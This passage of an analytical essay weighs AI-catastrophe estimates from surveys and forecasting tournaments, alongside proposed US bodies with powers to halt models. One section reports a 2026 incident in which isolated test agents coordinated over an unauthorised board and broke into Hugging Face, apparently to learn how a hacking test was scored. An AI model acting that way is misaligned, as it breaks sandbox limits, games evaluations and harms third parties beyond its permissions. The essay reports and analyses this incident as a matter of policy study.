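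Publishing methods is the easiest safeguard. If a body says in advance which tests it will run and which results would worry it, outsiders can check whether its head followed the method or a hunch. But developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen, and nobody should publish a detailed test of whether a model can design a pathogen. Somebody also has to choose the threshold for concern, and a frightened official may well choose a lower one. Publication is still an improvement, because it lets more people debate that judgement before the tests are run.

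### The bodies proposed in late 2026

Until recently, most of this mattered little in practice in the United States, because the institute at the centre of the dispute couldn't stop anything. Several proposals would now give somebody that power. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), though Trump can still veto what they pass.

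| Proposal | What it would allow | Who would use the power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use | The Commerce Secretary; a new Under Secretary would write the rules |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ordering a company to throttle, suspend or shut down a system | The Homeland Security secretary |
| Abdul El-Sayed's plan | Inspecting labs, blocking releases, ordering a pause or a shutdown | The head of a new cabinet-level agency |
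| California proposals | Emergency shutdown orders and a cap on AI that improves itself | Depends on a law the legislature has yet to pass |

El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, campaigned for a "Cabinet-Level, Independent AI Safety Agency" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026). Those two features are hard to combine, because the president can usually fire cabinet members at will, while the head of an independent agency normally has some protection from dismissal. Whether the president can fire the agency's head matters more than the head's opinion of AI, because a head who can be fired will find it hard to order a pause that the president opposes. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence that would also review models (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*).

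David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects to any such department. According to Freedom Bunker, he expects regulators to use their power over model approval to suppress "disinformation" and dissent. He fears the power itself, so appointing someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% wouldn't reassure him.

Hashim and colleagues write that California's proposals come from a report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, and that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on them with the legislature from January. The D.C. Circuit's two tests don't bind state officials, but the constitutional guarantee of due process does.

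The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has the most detailed text. The details may change, because Trahan issued a summary of a revised version on 19 November but no full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single line of definitions, which provides only that the Secretary appoints this person. That line sets no qualifications for the post. But the Under Secretary would license outside organisations to assess the largest developers, and the bill requires those organisations to be independent of the AI industry.

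*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the president nominates every other Under Secretary of Commerce and the Senate confirms them. It adds that an earlier draft gave most of these duties to the director of the US institute, with $100 million a year. Skipping the Senate would remove one of the few occasions for questioning a candidate in public. Wiblin suggests that senators use confirmation hearings to challenge nominees whose views on AI differ sharply from the Senate's, though he thinks this is the least important of four things Congress could do without having to override a veto.

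The bill does limit the Under Secretary in other ways. Each regulation requires public notice and comment, so the "unalterably closed mind" test would presumably apply. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold above which the law covers a model but couldn't lower it, so an alarmed official couldn't extend the law to smaller models, though a relaxed one could exempt larger ones.

Power over a single model would belong to the Secretary, a politician. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the steps:

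- The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". It lasts up to 45 days.
- The company can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
- A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
- The company can challenge a final order in federal court.

A "catastrophic" risk here means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, for example through a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. Nobody can tell from a 30% estimate of human extinction whether a particular model poses that risk this month.

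Even so, the Secretary's own judgement would matter most at the start, when the checks are weakest. The bill allows a provisional order without a technical assessment and, if the danger is too urgent, without advance notice. Courts could review only constitutional claims until a final order followed. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, would then hear the company's complaint about the Secretary's own order. Company A should worry more about that arrangement than about an estimate in an old blog post.

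The bill also requires ordinary assessments to consider probability. Licensed assessors must judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both, and the Under Secretary must decide whether an assessor's plan is good enough to ensure that they do. An Under Secretary who thinks disaster quite likely and one who thinks it far-fetched could read the same plan, follow every rule and reach opposite decisions. A court that asked only whether the decision was reasonable would probably uphold either.

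## How far catastrophe estimates can be trusted

If a court would uphold either of those Under Secretaries, a president choosing between them would want to know whose estimate is closer to the truth. Nobody can check directly, because no such disaster has happened, and if one did, there might be no survivors to check the estimates. The evidence is indirect and consists of surveys of AI researchers, a forecasting tournament held in 2022 and the behaviour of AI agents in the summer of 2026.

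The estimates widely reported in September 2026 are a poor place to start because they are answers to different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who gave no number in his written accounts of working at UK AISI, said about 50% in an interview, apparently without specifying a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

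### How unusual a 20% estimate is

Surveys at least put the same question to many people. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which invited about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. Everyone answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, and one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) gives these results.

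| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Will humans' inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Will AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Will the long-run effect of such AI be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

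The mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

The second row is odd because the median answer to the second question was twice the median answer to the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second answer can't logically be higher. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but researchers as a group evidently found the disaster more plausible when the question named a cause.

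Wording changed other answers much more. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. The effect can be much larger among people outside the field. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 tournament, gave some college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These graduates' estimates of the danger from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who got the question without such prompts. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers are probably harder to sway, because they are used to numbers, but accept that framing effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of even the averages.

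AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a press report from Hungary's Portfolio.hu, 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 responses (10%), and 1,580 people remained after the survey team removed those invited by mistake. The median answer to the first question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three extinction questions together, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

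The median's doubling from 5% to 10% makes the change in researchers' answers look larger than it was. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and the median jumps once more than half of the answers are 10% or higher. In 2023 that share was about 47% across the three questions, so only about one researcher in 25 needed to move from below 10% to 10% or above.

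An estimate of 10% or more is therefore an ordinary opinion among AI researchers. A rule against such estimates would exclude about half of the people who answered the latest edition of the survey, more than the older median of 5% suggested. A candidate who says 20% is above the median but below the top quarter of respondents, who gave 25% or more. The bottom quarter gave 1% or less. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but this field doesn't have one.

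All of this assumes that the people who answered resemble the nine in ten who didn't. Katja Grace, who led the survey, gives her reasons for thinking nonresponse bias is small in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit because the survey mentioned extinction. Most usefully, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

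That is good evidence that activists didn't produce the 5%. It is weaker evidence about the mean, which a few very worried people can pull upwards. It also doesn't cover the newer 10% median, which comes from an edition with a lower response rate. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who might be more or less worried than others, are probably underrepresented too, because those companies publish less than they used to. Open Philanthropy, the donor behind the RAND grant, helped pay for the 2023 survey. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has had little reason to please anyone.

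The larger problem is that the survey's questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls that headlines in January 2024 all reported some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but Grace suspects that literal extinction is a small part of what many respondents had in mind. The survey therefore matches the concerns of a candidate worried about AI takeover fairly well, but it is a poor match for one who expects everybody to die.

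A researcher can also put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and rarely think about it. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries and, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, "found a very different story". Portfolio.hu reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Grace points out that only 4% of those invited to take the survey responded. Even if everyone had responded, the 3% finding could be consistent with estimates of 10%, just as many homeowners would admit to some chance of a fire but mention the mortgage if asked what worries them.

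Opinion may have changed since these answers were given. When AI Impacts asked in December 2024 what pace of progress would make people most optimistic, 34% chose faster than the current pace and 34% chose slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, but the older answers could not reflect what AI agents did in 2026.

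### Specialists and superforecasters

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts on AI, not on forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with proven forecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 people it recruited were superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Most of the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general.

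Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists. The institute then merged the teams and had them argue again. It rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), far more than people usually spend on a survey.

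Grace and colleagues list the median estimates that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the medians.

| Group | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

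Participants in the tournament also estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among the AI experts.

The AI experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', but there were few AI experts, so their range is wide and overlaps with the superforecasters'. The gap is clearer for the general existential risk experts, whose whole range lies above the superforecasters' even though there were only 15 of them. These experts had made the subject their career, and even their median was below 5%. A candidate who puts the chance of *extinction* by 2100 at 20% would have been well above the typical member of any group in the tournament. The comparison doesn't apply to a candidate who gives 20% as the chance of losing control, because that is a broader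 question.

Outside the tournament, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average as of March 2026, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). That estimate covers every cause, so their figure for AI alone must be lower.

Debate barely narrowed the gap between the specialists' estimates and the superforecasters'. If either group had known facts that the other had missed, dozens of hours of discussion should have closed some of the gap. It stayed open, which suggests that the two sides had different priors, the starting assumptions people bring to the evidence. Superforecasters tend to start from how rarely predictions of doom come true, while specialists may start from how strange it would be for people to stay in charge of something much cleverer than they are. Neither side can learn which starting point is right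 just by hearing the other's facts.

The superforecasters have a track record and the specialists don't, but they earned it on questions about the next few months or years, with plenty of similar past events to learn from. Forecasting an AI catastrophe means looking further ahead with few if any similar events to draw on, so the record is a weak reason to favor the superforecasters' estimates. The tournament also finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

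### Being right about speed and being right about danger

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, including ones on AI benchmarks, renewable energy and bioweapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. So the short-range record gives a minister no reason to trust one group over the other.

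Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that later occurred, and the experts gave 24.6%. Those figures come from a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, so they deserve some caution.

Underestimates of this kind have continued. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters every month, as described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Another of its 2026 reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. In 2023, for example, respondents to the AI Impacts survey collectively expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. In October 2026, OpenAI released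 more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models. The company warns that some may contain errors, but if even a handful hold up, 22 years was far too long.

Fast progress on AI benchmarks bears mainly on whether somebody builds AI capable of causing a catastrophe, and much less on whether such AI would then cause one. People with high estimates were right to expect this progress when sceptics didn't, but it vindicates their estimates less than they often think.

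A superforecaster could reach a 0.38% risk of extinction by giving a 50% chance that anyone builds such AI by 2100, and a 0.76% chance of extinction if they do. If the progress of 2026 convinced her that someone was certain to build it, her estimate would double to 0.76%, still only a quarter of the AI experts' 3%. Faster progress alone could raise an estimate from 0.38% to 20% only if the forecaster had initially seen about a 2% chance of anyone building such AI this century.

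Faster progress could raise her second number too, because it leaves less time to work out how to control the systems. Sceptics who underestimated the speed of AI progress should therefore raise their own estimates somewhat. But they can't work out by how much from benchmark scores, and a person can be right about how fast AI will improve but badly wrong about whether it will turn against people.

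Waiting won't do much to show which estimates are right either. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, complains that claims of doom are unscientific because nobody can say what would disprove them, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She has a point about most of the figures in circulation. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of deaths from an AI takeover by 2036 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If there are none, the first will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the result would favour the second forecaster by odds of only 1.1 to 1.

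Williams's forecast of a 70% chance within three years is much bolder. It assumes that governments and companies don't slow AI down. On that assumption, three years without a catastrophe would favour the 1% forecast over his by more than three to one. If AI is slowed down, the outcome won't test his forecast. The warnings of an official who helps to prevent a disaster are hard to judge for the same reason, since she will look much like one who was wrong all along.

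### What the July break-in should change

When a forecast of catastrophe can't be scored, people look for smaller events that would be more likely if the danger were real. The most discussed one happened between 11 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's researchers didn't know it was happening, according to *Bloomberg*, as cited by Insider.gr, and the company didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, the testing group that began as Christiano's project, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Other companies soon admitted to similar incidents.

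Hundreds of agents cooperated to get out of a test, and the people in charge found out afterwards. To people who were already worried, this looks like a small version of what they had predicted. They have long argued that an AI pursuing almost any goal will find it useful to gain access, gather resources and avoid interference, whether or not anyone asks it to. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) calls the episode partly what "AI doomers have worried about for a long time", because the agents broke the law to finish a task. In September, Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

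A sceptic would first point out that the agents hacked during an OpenAI test of how well they could hack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which is closer to cheating on an exam than to a bid for power. Nobody was hurt, and the isolation failed because a company had built it badly, which engineers know how to do better.

The sceptic can add that a break-in falls far short of extinction. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that he could easily imagine a much cleverer AI tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. That scenario depends on an AI that doesn't exist yet, and the laboratory work would be hard. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, says that making a virus depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of assembly right, and "if one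 piece is out of the place, the whole thing collapses". Even Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction above 10%, says the risk from today's models is low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

How much the break-in should change someone's estimate depends on how much more likely it was if the danger is real than if it isn't. If it was twice as likely, someone who began at 20% should now be at about 33%, and someone who began at 1% should be at about 2%. Both have responded sensibly to the same event by doubling their odds, but the gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to about 31.

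"Twice" is an invented figure, and the two sides' real disagreement is over what the ratio should be. People worried about catastrophe would say it is higher, since they described this behaviour years in advance. Sceptics would say it is close to one, because careless isolation and agents trained to hack would produce a break-in in either world. I find a modest ratio more believable than either. The break-in shows that agents don't always stay within the limits people set for them, and anyone whose low estimate assumed they would should raise it a good deal. But the agents left a trail of 70,000 messages and files, and nothing they did shows that such systems could keep control once people started trying to take it back. Most of the disagreement between 1% and 20% is about whether they could.

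The break-in was an accident during testing, so it is much stronger evidence about that nearer danger than about catastrophe. Before he joined the US institute, Christiano judged that such accidents were a much smaller risk than underestimating a model. One accident, with no deaths, doesn't prove him wrong, but it does mean that the head of a safety body has to worry about the safety of its own tests, however likely he or she thinks a catastrophe is.

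### Who ends up studying the risk

Supporters of worried candidates also argue that people become more worried as they learn more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts knew little about the core ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were also the least concerned. In the much larger survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.

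The survey result has two possible explanations. The arguments may be good, and people who study them come to see that, or people who already find the arguments convincing may be more likely to study them. Most people who have studied homeopathy for years believe it works, and the same is true of vaccines, so we can't judge from a link between familiarity and belief whether the arguments are good.

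Before a public event at Harvard on AI's existential risk, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. There is a similar pattern within the field. In an older survey of 44 people, discussed in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher estimates than everyone else, as a commenter had predicted.

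Studies of experts on AI risk can build this sorting into their design. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the views of 272 experts on AI's harms, required them to have either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. These criteria are a sensible way to find knowledgeable people, but they would usually exclude an academic who looked into AI takeover for six months, concluded it wasn't a serious concern and went back to computer vision.

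The fairest test would have people with no prior interest in the subject study it properly and then estimate the risk. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament came closest to this. The institute chose them for their forecasting record, and they spent dozens of hours on the questions and argued with specialists, yet most still put the risk far below 1%. This is evidence against the idea that anyone who looks into the danger will come to share the fear. It isn't strong evidence, because a few months of part-time debate is much less than a career of study, and because the same forecasters underestimated AI progress in that tournament.

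Self-selection also affects low estimates. A researcher who thought her work had a 20% chance of ending in disaster might well leave AI, so those who stay would be less worried, on average, than the full group of people who have understood the subject. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, so a survey of AI company staff would no longer include him.

### What a minister can infer from a candidate's 20%

When a candidate puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, a minister learns mostly about the candidate. The candidate's estimate is within the normal range for AI researchers, since about half of those in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 10% or more. She takes loss of control seriously enough to work on it. She may well have learned the subject among people who share her view, which is one more reason to have outsiders review her work.

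If a candidate to lead an AI safety body puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, the minister choosing among candidates shouldn't conclude that the risk is 20%. Surveys already show that many AI researchers give similar figures, and one more such estimate, from someone in a field that attracts people worried about AI, adds almost no evidence. Her estimate also doesn't show that she is good at forecasting, or that a rival who says 1% hasn't done the reading. Many careful people who did the reading arrived at figures below 20%.

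I doubt that we can learn much about someone's judgement from an estimate between about 1% and 30%. A more extreme estimate would be more informative. Either 0% or 99% would be a sign of overconfidence, because nothing in the surveys, the tournament or the events of 2026 could justify it.

A low estimate can also mislead a minister about what to do. A reader commenting on Hanania's article points out that forecasters who aren't very worried may expect governments to step in and prevent the disaster. If so, a candidate who puts the risk at 2% is already assuming a competent safety body, and the low estimate isn't a good reason to do without one. The minister needs to ask what each candidate expects the government to do.

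Whoever appoints the head of an AI safety body could learn more from asking each candidate what they expected AI agents to be doing by the end of 2026, and whether they wrote it down at the time, than from asking for their estimates of catastrophe. Someone who predicted in 2024 that agents would break out of a company's tests within two years, and said roughly how, has shown a skill that a testing body regularly needs. So has someone who correctly predicted that a much-feared ability wouldn't appear by then.

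## Whether a high estimate predicts policy judgement

Good predictions about AI agents would show that a candidate understands the technology, but a minister also needs to know how the candidate would respond to a worrying test result. People on both sides tend to assume that a candidate's estimate of the chance of catastrophe predicts this response. Supporters hope, and opponents fear, that an official who puts that chance at 20% will take precautions that one who puts it at 1% would skip. Researchers have tested this assumption only indirectly, mostly by surveying people who will never hold such a job.

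### Surveys of risk and policy views

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closest to testing whether a high estimate predicts policy judgement. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. He asked when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a scale of 1 to 5.

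Respondents who thought that others overstate catastrophic risks also tended to see future AI as a tool without goals of its own, and to want AGI sooner. Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the claim that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 1.8 among those who would never build it. Field describes the link between when respondents wanted AGI and how serious they thought the risk was as one of the strongest in his data.

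So views on risk and policy do go together, at least among people who answer such surveys. But the link may be too weak to predict much about one candidate. Field's map of related beliefs includes any correlation of 0.25 or more, and at that strength one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another. AI safety researchers made up about a tenth of his sample, or at most ten people, and most of them came from the fellowship programme where he did the study. Their answers were far from everyone else's on several questions, and a small group of outliers can strengthen correlations across a whole sample. Field also never asked for a probability, despite his paper's title, and someone who puts the risk at 10% but keeps hearing 50% could honestly say that people overstate it.

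The link almost disappears for milder policies. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth of respondents agreed with both. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Industry respondents rejected that claim slightly more firmly than the safety researchers, but the groups are too small for the difference to mean much.

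An older survey found even wider agreement about testing. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent 50 proposed practices for AI companies to 92 experts in spring 2023, and 51 replied. On average, 85% agreed with each practice. Agreement was 98% for tests of dangerous capabilities and for audits by outsiders. Respondents from AI companies agreed most strongly, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.16 for academics.

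Schuett and colleagues asked respondents about their gender and employer but not about their estimates of the risk, so nobody can use the survey to link those estimates to policy views. They also chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, which probably left out most of the committed sceptics. Still, 98% of respondents wanted dangerous-capability tests, so a respondent's catastrophe estimate can't do much to predict whether he or she wanted them. Respondents disagreed more about costly measures. About 16% opposed asking companies to avoid sudden jumps in capability, the highest opposition to any item.

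Other surveys have asked about both risk and policy. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 American voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 harms, and to say whether AI progress should pause, slow down, continue as it is or speed up. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI separately from support for bans, such as a global ban on data centres big enough to train AI smarter than humans. The distinction is sensible because a worried person may well want to slow AI but oppose a ban. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which voters thought large-scale harms were more likely than AI experts did, but both groups favoured regulation.

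None of these surveys tracked anyone who went on to hold office, and no study appears to have compared officials' catastrophe estimates with their later decisions. Such a study would be hard to do because few officials have published an estimate.

### People who don't fit the pattern

Individual cases are weaker evidence than a survey, but they show how poorly an estimate can predict someone's policy views. Dario Amodei's estimate is high, at 25%, yet he runs Anthropic, which builds frontier models. In a recent essay he argued that the size of the risk is "something we could change with our actions", and that the right choices could make it very small. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to take this position, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. This suspicion is fair, and it suggests that someone's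 job can shape their policy views at least as much as their estimate does.

Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard who recently did a research residency at UK AISI, is the opposite case. He is relatively unworried about rogue AI wiping people out, yet he says in Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he supports a pause in AI development. He fears that a handful of companies will gain enormous power and leave the public enfeebled. He would also halt research on making superintelligent systems follow their creators' goals, which many people with high estimates consider essential. A government that hired Casper for his low estimate, hoping he would favour light regulation, would have misjudged his policy views.

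In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up to the 2022 forecasting tournament, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. They read, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an almost total, permanent collapse by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

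One sceptic nevertheless wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, because both were "too damn high". Another said that the sceptics considered a 1% risk high. These are two people's remarks, and the study didn't measure policy views systematically. But a minister might appoint someone like them in the belief that an official with a low estimate would be relaxed about the risk.

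People who give high estimates may also favour fairly ordinary remedies. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 AI risks a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Such an outcome could be much less severe than extinction, since $100 billion in losses would count. The experts thought practical measures and sensible regulation could reduce the worst risks, though several would stay at 10% or more. The study recommends measures such as liability rules, compulsory insurance and monitoring, which governments already apply to other industries.

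Estimates also depend partly on policy, so it is hard to treat them as its cause. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates during the 2023 project, and three of those six said this was because governments and the public had started to respond to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. If that person had been running a safety body well, their estimate should have fallen further, even if their view of what AI could do had not changed.

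The two groups differed most on timing. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%. Someone who expects the change in 2450 has little reason to support a pause this year, however bad they think it will be.

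### Christiano's policies from 2023 to 2026

Christiano's record shows the effect of timing in one person, because the policy he supported changed a lot while his estimate changed little. In October 2023, six months after publishing his 22% estimate for AI takeover, he defended a plan that relied on "responsible scaling policies" and let companies keep building more powerful models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines these as policies in which a company states which AI abilities its current safeguards can handle, and which abilities would make it too dangerous to release or train stronger models until the safeguards improve.

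Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that even early policies like Anthropic's reduced the risk by making protective measures urgent and by making a pause more likely if a company couldn't get those measures ready in time. He also guessed that a very good policy could cut the risk about tenfold, because clear signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before a disaster. One commenter called that figure "wild", arguing that much of the outcome depends on how hard the underlying problem is.

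He didn't think voluntary policies could replace regulation. He accepted that a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause would reduce the risk further, but he expected it to be costly and politically difficult, and he didn't want it to be the only option. So in 2023, despite his 22% estimate, he was not demanding an immediate halt.

By November 2026, Christiano did want a kind of halt. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises him as arguing in their interview that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Algorithmic progress means finding better ways to build and train models, rather than using more computing power. He worries that China could steal a superintelligent model, or the methods for making one, while the model was still improving rapidly. The company that built it would then find it very hard to slow down, even if it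 saw its own models going wrong.

His estimate doesn't explain the change, because in both 2023 and 2026 he gave roughly even odds of a takeover if developers took no serious precautions. The date he expects powerful AI has changed much more. In his 2023 interview with Patel, he put the chance of very powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. Spread evenly, 15% over seven years is a little over 2% a year, so the chance he gives for a single year has risen more than tenfold. The comparison is rough because he may have had different kinds of AI in mind.

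New evidence changed Christiano's timeline. In passages of the interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Christiano says his most obvious forecasting mistake was that things "moved way faster than I anticipated". He cites AI systems' performance in mathematics and computer science, and reports from Anthropic and METR that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled within a year. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) adds that Christiano saw October's burst of AI mathematics as a warning. He argued that if AI research sped up in the same way, people could have very little time to react. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. He also thinks the METR report only confirmed what people should already have expected, so evidence that greatly surprised Christiano did not surprise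 Mowshowitz, though both are worried about AI.

An estimate with a deadline would have tracked Christiano's policy judgement much better. Multiplying his 2023 figures gives about a 3% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2030 and lead to a takeover. He now puts the risk of a takeover in the next year alone closer to 10% than to 1%. His well-known 22% estimate had no deadline, so it left out the near-term risk, which is the part of his view that later changed.

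His decision rule seems to have stayed the same throughout. A responsible scaling policy requires a company to stop when its safeguards fall behind its models' abilities, and in 2026 he thinks the companies' security has fallen behind. Opponents can fairly say that someone worried about catastrophe did end up asking for a pause, as they feared. But his October 2023 post had set out the conditions under which he would do so, which officials could not have inferred from his probability estimate.

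### Kokotajlo and Erdil

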